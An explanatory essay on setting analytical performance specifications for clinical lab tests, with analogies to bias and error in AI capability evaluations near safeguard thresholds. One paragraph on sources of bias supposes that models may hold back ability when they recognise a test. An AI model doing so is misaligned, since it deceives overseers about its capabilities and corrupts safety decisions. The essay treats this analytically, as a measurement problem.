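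Model 2 is popular largely because the data exist. The EFLM's database has estimates of biological variation for 185 substances and calculates the specifications automatically. But the studies behind these estimates vary in quality, and the method works only for substances that stay around a steady level. Illness, the time between samples and the substance's concentration can also change the biological variation.

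Specialists disagree about how closely Model 2 reflects medical needs. Fraser considers the two rules firmly grounded in the main uses of test results, monitoring and diagnosis, while Ceriotti and colleagues see no direct link to clinical use. Fraser has a good case on monitoring, since a doctor must distinguish a change in a patient's condition from the patient's normal day-to-day variation. His case is weaker on diagnosis, because the bias rule concerns reference limits, and Jones and colleagues doubt that it fits other decision points, such as the HbA1c limit of 48 mmol/mol.

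### Model 3: what laboratories can already achieve

Model 3 bases the specification on current performance, which can mean the best performance that is technically possible or the level that a certain percentage of laboratories reach, such as 80%. The figures are easy to get, often from external quality assessment, but they may have nothing to do with what patients need. If every laboratory measures a substance badly, a bad test will meet the specification, and if they all measure it extremely well, the specification may require more precision than patients need.

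Model 3 is more useful when combined with the others. Sandberg and colleagues explain in the Milan statement that if even the best laboratories fall short of what Model 1 or 2 requires, the technology has to improve. If most laboratories reach a certain level, the ones that don't may need to change how they work.

### Which model for which test?

Ceriotti and colleagues assign a test to Model 1 if it has a central role in decisions about a specific disease, with agreed decision limits, and there are valid data on outcomes. Examples are cholesterol, HbA1c, glucose and troponin. A test without such a role goes into Model 2 if the substance it measures stays at a steady level in the body, again provided there are valid data. Sodium, calcium and creatinine in the blood are examples. All other tests go into Model 3, including many urine tests, because concentrations in urine rise and fall to keep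 those in the blood stable. Some tests are placed in Model 3 only until better data are available.

The list shows where each test should go in principle. Ceriotti and colleagues did not check whether studies of outcomes or biological variation existed for each test. They put TSH, the hormone that stimulates the thyroid gland, in Model 1 because treatment guidelines contain definite limits for it. They acknowledged that no clinical trial has examined how the test's quality affects the use of those guidelines.

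One substance can need several specifications, because the decisions and the consequences of a wrong result differ between settings. For glucose, Sandberg and colleagues suggest simulating the effect on patients in critical care (Model 1b), running outcome studies for people with type 1 diabetes who test themselves (Model 1a), or using biological variation as a more general approach (Model 2). For haemoglobin, Ceriotti and colleagues use Model 1 for diagnosing anaemia, where there are fixed limits, but allow Model 2 for monitoring a patient.

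The precision a test needs can vary greatly with its purpose. Beta-hydroxybutyrate builds up in the blood in diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Horvath and colleagues describe a study that worked out how precise the test for it must be for two purposes. To sort patients into four diagnostic categories with more than 99% certainty, a CV just under 21.5% was enough, assuming no bias. To detect a fall from 3 to 2.5 mmol/L during treatment with 99% probability, the CV had to be 5%. Detecting the fall requires more precision because it is small compared with the gaps between categories, and because the errors in both measurements affect the difference between them.

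A test can be good enough for one purpose but not for another. For example, a rapid, approximate cortisol test helps doctors while they take blood from the veins of the adrenal glands, but it is not good enough to diagnose excess cortisol. If a laboratory uses one test for several purposes and cannot separate them, Jones and colleagues suggest that it apply the strictest specification.

### Goals and requirements

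Sometimes no available test meets the specification. Horvath and colleagues therefore distinguish between a goal and a requirement. A goal is the quality people would like and might reach with better technology, while a requirement is the quality a laboratory must have and can realistically achieve now. Writers often use "specification" for both, which confuses the people who have to apply it.

Sodium, for example, varies so little in a healthy person that routine tests generally fail even the minimum level for imprecision under Model 2. That limit would be useless for checking laboratories, because nearly all of them would fail, but it gives manufacturers a goal. Jones and colleagues caution that clinical studies are still needed to show whether a more precise sodium test would improve patients' health.

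A conference in Prague in October 2023 concluded that "specification" should preferably mean something current tests can meet and that anything out of reach should be called a goal, according to a paper by Thelen and Lantman quoted in *So long, Specifications! Gear up for Goals* (Westgard, 2024). Westgard calls the change either "an admission of defeat" or an acceptance of reality. He also criticizes the conference more generally and defends total allowable error, a single limit on combined bias and imprecision. Some participants wanted to remove it from the EFLM's database.

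His complaint about the wording is partly fair, because a new name does not reduce the number of patients a test misclassifies. But keeping two numbers is useful, because a laboratory that meets the requirement but misses the goal knows that its test is as good as it can currently expect and that doctors should still be careful with the results.

### One model or all three?

Assigning each test to one model makes the choice of specification easier to explain and prevents a laboratory from simply picking whichever model gives the loosest limit. Panteghini and colleagues accept that tests will not meet all the resulting specifications at once, but consider this useful because the failures show which technical limitations to work on first.

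Jones and colleagues argue that laboratories should look at the evidence from all three models even after assigning a test to one. Two of them, Ceriotti and Sandberg, also helped to write the assignment procedure. The paper's main reason is that the models limit each other. Triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, have a within-person CV of 19.7%, while the test's CV across one country was below 3.5%. At that level the test adds less than 2% to the scatter in a person's results. If a Model 1 study led to the conclusion that triglyceride tests had to be more precise, meeting that requirement would achieve almost nothing. Doctors who needed a more certain answer would do better to take several samples and average the results.

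Current technology can also limit how precise a test can be. When doctors treat moderately high sodium, they try not to let it fall by more than 0.5 mmol/L an hour, or about 0.3%, because a faster fall can cause swelling of the brain. The protocol that Jones and colleagues cite calls for a test every six hours. Even if new evidence showed that hourly checks were better for patients, laboratories could not reliably measure such small changes, because sodium tests have a CV of about 0.5%.

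From cases like these, Jones and colleagues derive two conditions that should always apply. A test does not need to be more precise than biological variation makes worthwhile, and current technology must be able to meet any specification set for routine use. The first condition is persuasive if the estimate of biological variation is sound. The second is reasonable for a requirement, but applying it to a goal would hide the gap between what patients need and what laboratories can deliver.

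The two sides disagree less than this suggests. The Milan statement already allowed for combining models, and Jones and colleagues accept that one model may supply the final number. They mainly add a requirement to check that number against the other two models.

The 2023 conference in Prague was meant to turn the three models into practical recommendations. The abstract of *Analytical performance specifications* (2024), the editorial that introduced the conference papers, lists open questions, including whether to create a single database of specifications and how aspirational the specifications should be. A second Prague workshop, in 2025, dealt only with Model 1b. In their report on it, *Model 1b analytical performance specifications*, Horvath, Sandberg and colleagues write that specialists are still debating how best to set specifications and which model suits which test.

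For Model 2, a laboratory can look up the variation in the EFLM's database, and for Model 3 it can use results from external quality assessment. For Model 1b, somebody, usually a group of experts, first has to decide how many misclassified patients are acceptable. Horvath and colleagues warn that the experts' experience of existing tests always influences this decision.

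## How should bias and random error share one limit?

A doctor usually gets one number from a blood test, and that number contains both bias and random error. Reference laboratories can measure a sample many times and estimate the two separately, but clinical laboratories normally measure a patient's sample once. James Westgard and two colleagues introduced total analytical error in 1974 to suit single measurements, combining both kinds of error in one figure (Oosterhuis, 2017, *Analytical performance specifications in clinical chemistry*).

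The limit on this figure is the total allowable error. The usual check is

|bias| + 1.65 × CV ≤ total allowable error.

The vertical bars mean the direction of the bias does not matter. For HbA1c, the blood test for diabetes, US laboratories use a limit of 6%. If a laboratory's test reads 2% too high on average and has a CV of 1.5%, its total error is 2 + 1.65 × 1.5, or about 4.5%, so it passes.

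The 1.65 comes from the bell curve, in which 5% of results lie more than 1.65 standard deviations above the average. This laboratory's results average 2% above the true value, and one in 20 is more than 4.5% too high. Almost none are 4.5% too low, because that would put them more than four standard deviations below the average. The laboratory therefore only has to consider one side of the curve.

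When there is no bias, a multiplier of 1.65 leaves 5% of results beyond the limit in each direction, or 10% in all, so a laboratory that wants 95% of its results within the limit has to use 1.96. Pereira (2026) gives both multipliers in *CLSI EP21 Reaffirms Total Analytical Error as the primary-principle for performance*, and adds that the formula assumes a bell curve and can miss rare gross errors, drift and differences between batches of reagent.

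The 2025 edition of the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute's guideline EP21 describes a method that doesn't make this assumption. The tester measures patients' samples with both the new test and a comparison test, then finds the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences. The method requires at least 40 samples, and the guideline recommends about 120 for a typical study.

### The sigma metric

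Laboratories often express the same comparison as a sigma metric:

(total allowable error − |bias|) / CV.

The sigma metric is the number of standard deviations between the average result and the nearer limit. *New Goals for MU Goals* (Westgard, 2021) gives the example of an HbA1c test with an allowable error of 6%, a coefficient of variation of 1.5% and no bias, which has a sigma metric of 4. A bias of 2% would reduce it to (6 − 2)/1.5, or about 2.7.

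*Analytical Sigma metrics* (Westgard, Bayat and Westgard, 2018) rates a sigma metric of 6 as world class, 4 as good, 2 as poor and anything below 2 as unacceptable. At 6, a laboratory can expect fewer than four wrong results per million, even if the test's average drifts by 1.5 standard deviations over time. The check with 1.65 amounts to requiring a sigma metric of at least 1.65, so a test can pass it and still be unacceptable on this scale.

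The sigma metric also depends heavily on the allowable error. For calcium, Westgard and colleagues list a limit of 2.4% based on biological variation and one of 10% from German guidelines. An unbiased calcium test with a CV of 1% would have a sigma metric of 2.4 under the first limit and 10 under the second. Westgard and colleagues also report that schemes that severely penalize failing laboratories tend to have wider limits than purely educational ones.

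### Equal total error, unequal risk

Total error describes how far a result may be from the true value. A safeguard decision depends on which side of the threshold the result falls, and two evaluations with the same total error can differ greatly in how often their results fall on the wrong side.

Suppose the threshold is 50% and a model's true score is 52%. The table compares two evaluations of this model, assuming an allowable error of 6 points and using the standard error in place of the CV.

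| | Evaluation A | Evaluation B |
|---|---|---|
| Bias (points) | −4 | 0 |
| Standard error (points) | 1 | 3.42 |
| Independent tasks needed for that standard error | about 2,500 | about 210 |
| Total error (points) | 5.65 | 5.64 |
| Sigma metric | 2.0 | 1.75 |
| Chance of a missed crossing | 98% | 28% |

Results from evaluation A centre on 48%, two standard errors below the 50% threshold, so it almost always misses the model. Results from evaluation B centre on 52% and scatter widely, but most are above the threshold. Both evaluations pass the check, and evaluation A has the better sigma metric. A developer that chose evaluation A for that metric would use almost twelve times as many tasks as with evaluation B and miss the model far more often.

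Random error alone can make a tester miss a model above the threshold at most half the time, since at least half the results fall on the correct side. Bias can make the tester miss it more often than that. The direction of the bias also matters. If evaluation A had a bias of +4 points, it would have the same total error but would almost never miss this model. Instead, it would raise a false alarm 98% of the time for a model with a true score of 48%.

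Cholesterol tests with the same total error can also misclassify different shares of people. CAP, the College of American Pathologists, told laboratories in 2012 that a test with a bias of 9% and no imprecision would put about 34% of people in the wrong cardiovascular risk category. A test with a bias of 3% and a CV of 3% would misclassify about 13%. Both tests have a total error of 9% if total error is the bias plus twice the CV. The misclassification rates are high partly because there are several limits between categories, all near the middle of the population's range.

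Cole and colleagues modelled the effect for LDL cholesterol, the main target of treatment to prevent heart disease. The US National Cholesterol Education Program had allowed a bias of up to 4%, a CV below 4% and a total error of up to 12%. Errors of that size could put up to 10% of patients in the wrong risk group. The researchers proposed lowering the limits for both bias and CV to 3%, which most tests can already meet. In their model, this reduced misclassification only modestly, by up to 10%, and the smaller bias helped more than the smaller CV.

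The broadest comparison is by Sun, Sampson and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Analytical Performance Specifications for Clinical Laboratory Tests*. They first generated results for four hypothetical tests, added bias and imprecision, and counted how many results fell on the wrong side of a fixed limit. They then ran simulations for 14 substances in the blood, using three sets of patients' results from the US National Institutes of Health.

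The effects of bias and imprecision on misclassification did not simply add up. The bell-curve formula gives the same result for the model with a true score of 52%. A bias of −1 point with no random error would never cause a miss, and a standard error of 1 point with no bias would cause one about 2% of the time. Together they would cause a miss 16% of the time. With a bias of −4 points, raising the standard error from 1 to 3.42 points would reduce the chance of a miss from 98% to 72%, because more random error pushes some results back over the threshold.

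Sun and colleagues also found that electrolytes such as sodium had misclassification scores among the highest, even though their limits on total error tend to be strict. The scores closely followed the ratio of the allowable error to the spread of results in the population. US rules, for example, allow an error of 4 mmol/L for sodium, which is only about 3% of a typical result but 40% of the width of a reference interval of 135 to 145 mmol/L.

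The position of the limit and the share of abnormal results also affected misclassification. The same must be true of AI evaluations. A 5-point error would not matter on Anthropic's multiple-choice virology test, where recent models scored more than 30 points above the cutoff. If the cutoff were 0.57, the same error could put any of those models on the wrong side of it.

### Correct the bias or allow for it?

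Some measurement specialists object to adding bias to random error at all. They argue that if a laboratory knows its test reads 2% too high, it should correct the results. The corrected result still has measurement uncertainty, the spread of values that could reasonably be the true one given that result. This uncertainty includes the random error and any doubt about the correction, combined by adding their squares and taking the square root.

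A tester who knew that evaluation A scored models 4 points too low could add 4 points to every result. If the correction were exact, the chance of missing the model would fall from 98% to about 2%. If the correction had a standard uncertainty of 2 points, the combined uncertainty would be √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2 points, and the chance of missing the model would be about 19%. Most of this uncertainty would come from the correction, so adding tasks would hardly reduce it.

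Total error usually treats the estimated bias as exact. Supporters have defended this by arguing that the uncertainty of the bias is small. Farrance, Badrick and Frenkel (2018), in *Uncertainty in measurement and total error*, reply that this uncertainty can be as large as the imprecision, citing a comparison of seven blood tests. Their other main argument is that uncertainties from different sources can be combined, including those in a value calculated from several measurements.

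A common formula for total allowable error adds the largest bias permitted under biological variation to 1.65 times the largest permitted CV, but Oosterhuis points out that each maximum assumes the other error is zero. With the calcium figures from the EFLM's database, the formula allows a total error of 2.3%. A laboratory with almost no imprecision could use all of this for bias, and would then flag about 10.5% of healthy people at the nearer reference limit. The separate bias rule allows only 4.4% of them to be flagged there.

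Supporters of total error mostly make practical arguments. They say laboratories understand the method, already have the data for it and cannot always eliminate bias. In an essay on the website of Westgard QC, which sells quality-control products, Pereira adds that doctors see the combined effect of bias and imprecision in a single result, which is either accurate enough for a decision or not.

For years, laboratories also lacked limits for measurement uncertainty. According to Westgard, the first concrete set appeared in 2021 and covered only 13 substances. That objection is weaker now, but bias is still difficult to correct.

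A European task group with members from both camps looked for a compromise. Its report, *The use of error and uncertainty methods in the medical laboratory* (Oosterhuis, Bayat and colleagues), calls the two approaches complementary. Total error suits quality control, where a laboratory measures a sample with an assigned value and can calculate how far off it was. Uncertainty suits patients' samples, whose true values are unknown. The international standard for medical laboratories, ISO 15189:2022, requires them to estimate measurement uncertainty but makes total error optional, as Westgard notes.

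The two sides are closer in practice than their argument suggests. Farrance and colleagues prefer to report bias and imprecision separately, but they point out that the international guide on measurement uncertainty also covers significant bias that remains uncorrected. The laboratory can report U + b, where U is the uncertainty calculated as though there were no bias and b is the bias. This is much the same calculation as total error.

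An AI evaluation is more like a test of a patient's sample than of a control sample, because nobody knows the model's true score. Bias should be corrected where possible, but a tester can't correct a bias of unknown size. The tester can still estimate how large it might plausibly be and allow for it. For a safeguard decision, this allowance must stay separate from the standard error and show whether the bias would raise or lower the score, or evaluations A and B will look equally good.

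### Where does the bias in AI scores come from?

Weak elicitation usually makes a score too low. Anterola and colleagues cite an improvement of up to 59% from a tenfold larger token budget. If a model that would score 52% with the larger budget gained that much from it, a tester using the smaller budget would measure about 33%, a bias of −19 points.

Training on test material makes a score too high. If a model has memorised the answers to a share c of the tasks and would otherwise score s, its score rises by c × (1 − s). A model with a true score of 48% that had memorised a tenth of the answers would score about 53%, enough to cause a false alarm at a 50% threshold. The same amount of memorisation adds less to a high score, because the model would have solved most of those tasks anyway.

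Faulty grading can raise or lower a score. Suppose a grading program rejects 8% of correct solutions and never accepts a wrong one. A model with a true score of 52% would then score about 48%, a bias roughly equal to that of evaluation A. If the program also accepted 8% of wrong solutions, the two errors would nearly cancel out for this model. But a model with a true score of 20% would score about 25%, because it produces many more wrong solutions for the program to accept. A tester therefore cannot measure a grader's bias on one model and apply the same correction to all the others.

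Revising a test can also change scores. After Anthropic updated its virology test, scores shifted by 3 and 4 points, which is about as large as the bias of evaluation A, though some of that shift may be random variation.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. They might hold back some of their ability, which lowers the score, or work more carefully than in ordinary use, which raises it. This bias is especially hard to estimate, because the tester would have to compare the result with the model's behaviour when it does not suspect a test. A narrow error bar does not rule the bias out, since a model that holds back consistently also produces consistent scores.

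Adding tasks does not reduce any of these biases if the tester collects and runs the new tasks the same way. They use the same prompt, token budget and grader, and the model may have seen them in training just as often. With the grader that rejects 8% of correct solutions, the tester misses the model with a true score of 52% about 67% of the time on 100 tasks and 98% on 2,500.

Whether an error counts as bias can depend on which conditions the tester keeps the same. Oosterhuis and colleagues give the example of recalibrating an instrument, which shifts every result that day in the same direction. Over many months and recalibrations, these shifts look like random scatter.

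If a tester uses one prompt throughout, that prompt's weaknesses affect the whole evaluation. If ten people each write a prompt independently, some of those weaknesses average out, and the differences between the scores show how much the choice of prompt matters. But if all ten people overlook the same useful tool, the average score is still too low.

### Making room for bias

A tester who wants to limit missed crossings has to subtract the bias allowance from the distance to the threshold before working out how much random error is acceptable. Suppose a model's true score is d points above the threshold, and the tester believes the evaluation could score it up to B points too low. In the worst case, the results centre only d − B points above the threshold. To keep the chance of a miss at or below 5%, the standard error must be no more than

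(d − B) / 1.65.

The 5% is only an example here, and a different tolerance would change the 1.65.

For a model 5 points above a threshold of 50%, a test without bias could have a standard error of up to 3.0 points, which takes about 270 independent tasks. An allowance of 2 points for downward bias leaves 3 points for random error, so the standard error can be at most 1.8 points, which takes about 750 tasks. If the allowance for bias is 5 points or more, no number of tasks is enough.

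For false alarms, the tester needs a separate allowance for upward bias, which can be very different from the allowance for downward bias. A tester who has written new, unpublished tasks but had little time for elicitation might allow 1 point for upward bias and 5 for downward bias. A single figure for total error would not show this difference.

Relying on biases in opposite directions to cancel out is risky. A model's score may be correct only because training on some of the tasks raised it by 3 points and a poor prompt lowered it by 3. If the tester then replaces those tasks but keeps the prompt, the score will be 3 points too low. A tester who has not measured both biases should therefore not use possible contamination to justify a smaller allowance for weak elicitation.

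Reducing the bias can also reduce the number of tasks needed. In the example with an allowance of 2 points, if better elicitation justified an allowance of 1 point, the number of tasks would fall from about 750 to 420. The tester would need evidence for the smaller allowance, such as a comparison of several prompts and token budgets in which further effort no longer raised the score.

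## How is a requirement computed from a clinical decision limit?

The last calculation covered a single model at a known distance from the threshold. A laboratory needs one requirement for the thousands of people it tests, some far from the decision limit and some very close to it. Model 1b, the indirect form of the outcome-based model from Milan, can be used to compute this requirement. Researchers simulate the test on a whole population, count the people whose results fall on the wrong side of the limit, and look for the largest error that keeps this number acceptable.

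### From true values to wrong decisions

*Towards a framework for outcome-based analytical performance specifications* (Smith, Shinkins and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 82 studies of this indirect kind and found that their various methods shared three steps. The researcher assigns true values to a population, adds measurement error to get the values a laboratory would report, and works out the consequences of the differences.

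True values can come from real test results or from an assumed distribution, such as a bell curve. Some studies spread the values evenly over a range, which is useful for studying what happens close to a limit. But this does not account for how common each value is, so it cannot give a requirement for a population unless people's values are spread evenly.

Real results have a different weakness because they already contain measurement error. A few studies corrected for this by subtracting the variance of the test's error from the variance of the results. If people's results have a standard deviation of 10 units and the test's error has a standard deviation of 3, the true values have a standard deviation of √(10² − 3²), or about 9.5. Most studies assumed that their starting values were accurate or did not discuss the error.

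For the second step, researchers usually rely on a formula of the kind that Boyd and Bruns set out in 2001:

measured value = true value + (true value × CV × z) + bias.

Here z is a random number from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose a person's true fasting glucose is 120 mg/dL, and the test has a CV of 5% and reads 2 mg/dL too high. If z is 1.2, the measured value is 120 + 7.2 + 2, or 129.2, which is above the diabetes limit of 126. If z is −0.5, the measured value is 119, still below the limit. The researcher repeats this for perhaps 10,000 true values, then starts again with a different CV and bias.

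Boyd and Bruns studied how accurate glucose meters have to be. People with diabetes use the meters to choose an insulin dose, so the study looked at whether meter error would lead to a wrong dose. Most of the other studies count only how many people the error moves across a limit, for example from healthy to diabetic.

Smith and colleagues illustrate the third step with an invented test on which healthy people average 30 units (standard deviation 5) and sick people average 60 (standard deviation 10). Their figures imply a cutoff of about 40, at which an error-free test would classify about 98% of each group correctly. With measurement error, the test must still detect at least 90% of sick people (its sensitivity) and clear at least 80% of healthy people (its specificity). If the test has no bias, its CV can be as high as 20%. If it has no random error, its bias can be anywhere from −8 to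 +6 units. The two limits on bias differ because the example sets separate tolerances for missing sick people and flagging healthy ones.

### Six blood tests

*APS calculator*, by Çubukçu, Vanstapel and colleagues, describes a free web tool that carries out these steps. (APS stands for analytical performance specification.) The user uploads a population's test results, enters the decision limits and sets a target for agreement, which is the share of people who stay in the same category after the tool adds error to their results. With a 95% target, up to 5% of people can be misclassified.

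The team tried the tool on 2017 to 2020 data from NHANES, a US national health survey, for adults aged 18 to 65. For glucose, they used the 2,758 people who had fasted for more than eight hours. The American Diabetes Association's limits divide fasting glucose into desirable (below 100 mg/dL), impaired (100 to 125) and diabetic (126 or more).

The tool treats each person's recorded result as the true value and adds random error at 331 levels of uncertainty, from zero to about 33% in steps of 0.1%. It runs each level ten times and averages the agreement. Çubukçu and colleagues removed bias from Boyd and Bruns's formula, reasoning that laboratories should correct any large bias and that smaller shifts become random scatter over time.

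The uncertainty of a glucose test must not exceed 3.0% for 90% agreement, 1.4% for 95%, and 0.3% for 99%. The table gives the limits for all six tests in the study, based on agreement across all categories.

| Test | 90% agreement | 95% agreement | 99% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fasting glucose | 3.0% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| Total cholesterol | 4.8% | 2.3% | 0.4% |
| HDL cholesterol | 5.6% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
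| Haemoglobin (men) | 8.5% | 5.6% | 1.6% |
| Triglycerides | 12.4% | 6.1% | 1.2% |
| Folate | 14.8% | 7.6% | 1.5% |

For glucose, 99% agreement requires a test ten times as precise as 90% agreement does. The three agreement targets correspond to the minimum, desirable and optimum quality levels in Model 2, but Çubukçu and colleagues say they chose the percentages arbitrarily.

### How many people are near the limit?

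A folate test can have almost five times the uncertainty of a glucose test and still meet the same target, because far fewer people have folate results close to a decision limit.

An error of +3 mg/dL moves everyone who is less than 3 mg/dL below the limit to the other side. An error of −3 does the same to everyone less than 3 mg/dL above it. The share of people on the wrong side therefore depends on the average size of the error and on how crowded the scale is near the limit. For bell-shaped errors the average size, ignoring direction, is about 0.8 times the standard deviation, so

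share misclassified ≈ 0.8 × σ × f,

where σ is the standard deviation of the error and f is the share of people per unit of the scale near the limit.

This reproduces the glucose result fairly well. In the NHANES data, a quarter of people had a fasting glucose between 95 and 102 mg/dL, or about 3.6% of people per mg/dL. An uncertainty of 3.0% is 3 mg/dL at the limit of 100, so the test misclassifies about 0.8 × 3 × 3.6%, or 8.6%, of people at that limit. The simulation gave 10%, and most of the difference comes from the second limit at 126.

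The limit for folate is 20 µg/L, and a quarter of people had levels between 13.7 and 20.2 µg/L. A band as wide as 1% of the limit contains about 0.8% of people for folate, compared with 3.6% for glucose. The ratio of these two percentages is close to the ratio of the two allowable uncertainties. The same explanation fits Sun and colleagues' simulations, in which strict limits for sodium still led to many misclassifications.

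The formula also gives a rough estimate of the precision needed in Boyd and Bruns's problem. Suppose a dosing rule adds one step of insulin for every 50 mg/dL of glucose, and patients' values are spread evenly. At around 200 mg/dL, a meter with a CV of 5% has a standard deviation of 10 mg/dL, and about 16% of doses would be wrong. Keeping wrong doses to 5% would require a CV of about 1.6%.

The approximation fails when the error is large enough to misclassify people further from the limit, where there may be more or fewer people than near it. For example, men have anaemia if their haemoglobin is below 130 g/L, but the median for men in the survey was 150, and three quarters of them were above 143. A man at 143 has practically no chance of a false result for anaemia when the uncertainty is 1.6%, but about a 14% chance when it is 8.5%, and many men have values near his. Relaxing the target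 from 95% to 90% doubles the permitted misclassification, but raises the permitted uncertainty only from 5.6% to 8.5%.

The tool also gives separate figures for each category, and these differ widely. For 90% agreement on the diabetic category alone, the uncertainty of the glucose test could be as high as 15.1%, because relatively few people have a result near 126.

For all three tests with exactly three categories, the limits for the middle category are identical to the overall ones, as expected if the tool calculates agreement over everybody tested, since nearly every misclassified person moves into or out of the middle category. If so, an uncertainty of 15.1% puts 10% of the people tested on the wrong side of the diabetes limit. With that uncertainty, someone with the median glucose of 102 mg/dL would have about a 6% chance of a result in the diabetic range. Most people in a general population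 don't have diabetes, so a test can reach 90% agreement and still produce many false diagnoses relative to true ones.

Users can check for this because the tool plots sensitivity and specificity for each category. Çubukçu and colleagues recommend starting from the overall figures, mainly because a laboratory would find it hard to apply several specifications to one test.

### Who sets the acceptable rate?

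*Moving to practice with the application of Milan model 1b-based analytical performance* (Panteghini, 2025) lists three matters that expert groups have highlighted in applying Model 1b: the acceptable misclassification rate, the patients and clinical pathway, and the test's intended use. Researchers have chosen very different acceptable misclassification rates. Çubukçu and colleagues cite 5% for the insulin doses in Boyd and Bruns's study, between 0.5% and 2.5% for folate, and 20% for vitamin D. When errors are small, the permitted error is roughly proportional to this rate, so the choice of rate can affect the specification more than anything else in the simulation.

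One way to set the rate is to ask doctors. Than and colleagues surveyed 1,029 emergency clinicians in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They asked what risk of a major cardiac event within 30 days would be acceptable when sending home a patient who had come to hospital with chest pain. Of the clinicians, 40% would accept a risk of 1% or more, and 55% would accept 0.5% or more. The researchers concluded that clinicians may expect a testing strategy to have a sensitivity of at least 99%.

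That conclusion changes the denominator. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 patients with chest pain will have a cardiac event. At 99% sensitivity, doctors would send one of those 100 home. If the other 900 also go home, a 1% risk among the patients sent home would allow about nine misses, or a sensitivity of about 91%. A 1% tolerance is therefore incomplete without its denominator, which here could be the patients who will have an event or the patients sent home.

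Doctors also disagree with their own professional bodies. In 2018 the American College of Emergency Physicians recommended accepting a miss rate of 1% to 2%. Three years later, Samuels, Cocchiarale and colleagues surveyed 126 people at an emergency medicine conference (*What is the acceptable miss rate for a major adverse cardiac event*, 2022). Only 31% were comfortable with the recommended rate, and half would accept no more than 0.1%. A survey at the same conference before the recommendation gave nearly the same result. The sample was small and the researchers could not calculate a response rate.

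Half of these clinicians wanted a lower risk than current methods can achieve. The best decision rule that Samuels and colleagues describe leaves a 0.4% risk in the patients it classes as low-risk. They suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain some of the caution, and note that hospital stays carry risks too, such as infections and unnecessary procedures. The survey question covered only missed events, so people who answered 0.01% did not have to say how many unnecessary admissions they would accept to reach it. "Major cardiac event" also covers outcomes of very different severity. In one study, 58% of these events were procedures to restore blood flow, and the rest were deaths or heart attacks.

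HbA1c has a longer history of such attempts, and the CVs from Model 1b studies still range from 2% to 9%. Loh, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Setting analytical performance specifications using HbA1c as a model measurand*, explain where some of the spread comes from. For monitoring a patient, researchers start from the smallest change between two results that matters. The smallest change that a test can reliably show, in percent, is

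√2 × Z × √(test's CV² + within-person CV²).

The formula includes √2 because both results contain error, and Z depends on the required confidence (1.96 for 95%). Doctors often regard a change of 0.5 percentage points in HbA1c as the smallest that counts as a response to treatment (on this scale, the diabetes limit of 48 mmol/mol is 6.5%). For a patient at 7%, that is a relative change of about 7%, so the two CVs combined can be at most about 2.6%.

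The six-country survey of general practitioners used the same formula and assumed a within-person CV of 4%. With that much natural variation, even a perfect test could not reliably show a change of less than 11%. This is partly why no allowable CV could be calculated at 95% confidence for several of the countries. At 80% confidence, the allowable CV for a rise in HbA1c ranged from 3.5% in the strictest country to 11% in the most lenient, and for a fall it ranged from 7.4% to 25%.

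### Weighing misses against false alarms

A single misclassification rate counts a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad. Lord and colleagues have proposed a five-step method for setting clinical requirements that uses net benefit instead. In its usual form,

net benefit = (true positives − w × false positives) / people tested.

The weight w is the harm of one false alarm divided by the benefit of finding one case. A doctor who would accept 20 unnecessary treatments to find one more case is using a w of 1/20.

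Suppose 1,000 people take a test and 100 of them have the disease. Test A finds 95 of the 100 and raises 80 false alarms. Test B finds 90 and raises 20. Test A misclassifies 85 people and test B misclassifies 30, so anyone who sets a limit on misclassification would prefer test B. If w is 1/20, however, test A has the higher net benefit, at 91 per 1,000 people compared with 89 for test B. If w is 1/5, test B has the higher net benefit, at 86 compared with 79. The two tests have the same net benefit when w is 1/12.

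Net benefit still depends on a value judgement, and different health systems may reasonably choose different weights. But to set a weight, experts must state how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one missed case. Neither the survey of emergency clinicians nor the 90, 95 and 99% targets required this.

Regulators sometimes set separate requirements for missed cases and false alarms before a test exists. For rapid COVID-19 tests, the UK's medicines regulator specified a sensitivity of at least 80%, and preferably 95%, and a specificity of at least 95%, and preferably 99%. A manufacturer can calculate the allowable error from these requirements. Industry, health professionals and regulators chose the figures by consensus, and critics can fairly question the choice of such round numbers.

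### Borrowing a rate from Model 2

Researchers can take a rate from the biological-variation model instead of choosing a new one. The model's bias rule allows a laboratory to flag an extra 1.9% of healthy people at one reference limit. A team of laboratory specialists used this rate in 2025. They selected 879 apparently healthy adults from NHANES, calculated reference limits for 14 common blood tests, and shifted the results up or down until 1.9% of people had crossed a limit.

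At the same rate, the simulation often allowed different biases from Model 2. For potassium, Model 2 allows a bias of 1.6% in either direction, while the simulation allowed −2.5% at the lower limit and only +0.4% at the upper one. For the liver enzyme ALT, Model 2 allows 9.3%, while the simulation allowed −15.6% and +9.3%. Model 2's formula assumes a symmetrical bell curve, but real results are often skewed, so more of them lie near one limit than the other.

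The team presented the numbers as an illustration and warned that some might be too strict. For sodium, the simulation allowed a bias of only 0.1%, or about 0.14 mmol/L. Laboratories generally report sodium in whole mmol/L, so many people share the same result, and a tiny shift can move them all across a limit at once. Rounding may therefore explain some of the strictest figures better than medical need does. The borrowed rate of 1.9% is also no better founded than the others, because it ultimately comes from the number of healthy people in a typical reference study.

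Çubukçu and colleagues are somewhat reassured that their limits resemble those derived from biological variation. The match is close for HDL cholesterol, with desirable limits of 2.9% and 2.8%, but not for triglycerides, where their limit is 6.1% and the biological-variation limit is 9.9%. They chose the 95% target arbitrarily, and a 99% target would have given a limit of 0.8% for HDL cholesterol, so a close match is weak evidence that either model is right.

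### Can the results be trusted elsewhere?

A specification from one population may be wrong for another. If a clinic has twice the share of patients near the limit, the same error misclassifies about twice the share of its patients. The specification also depends on what the test is used for. Çubukçu and colleagues caution that their glucose figures would not apply to adjusting insulin doses, which involves different limits.

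They answer the objection by letting laboratories upload data from their own patients. This works for a laboratory checking whether its test is good enough, but it is less helpful to a manufacturer, who cannot build a different test for every hospital. Loh and colleagues recommend common specifications across a region where possible, so that patients can move between hospitals. Somebody must still choose the reference population for a common specification. The strictest specification would protect everyone but might rule out cheaper tests that are adequate in most places.

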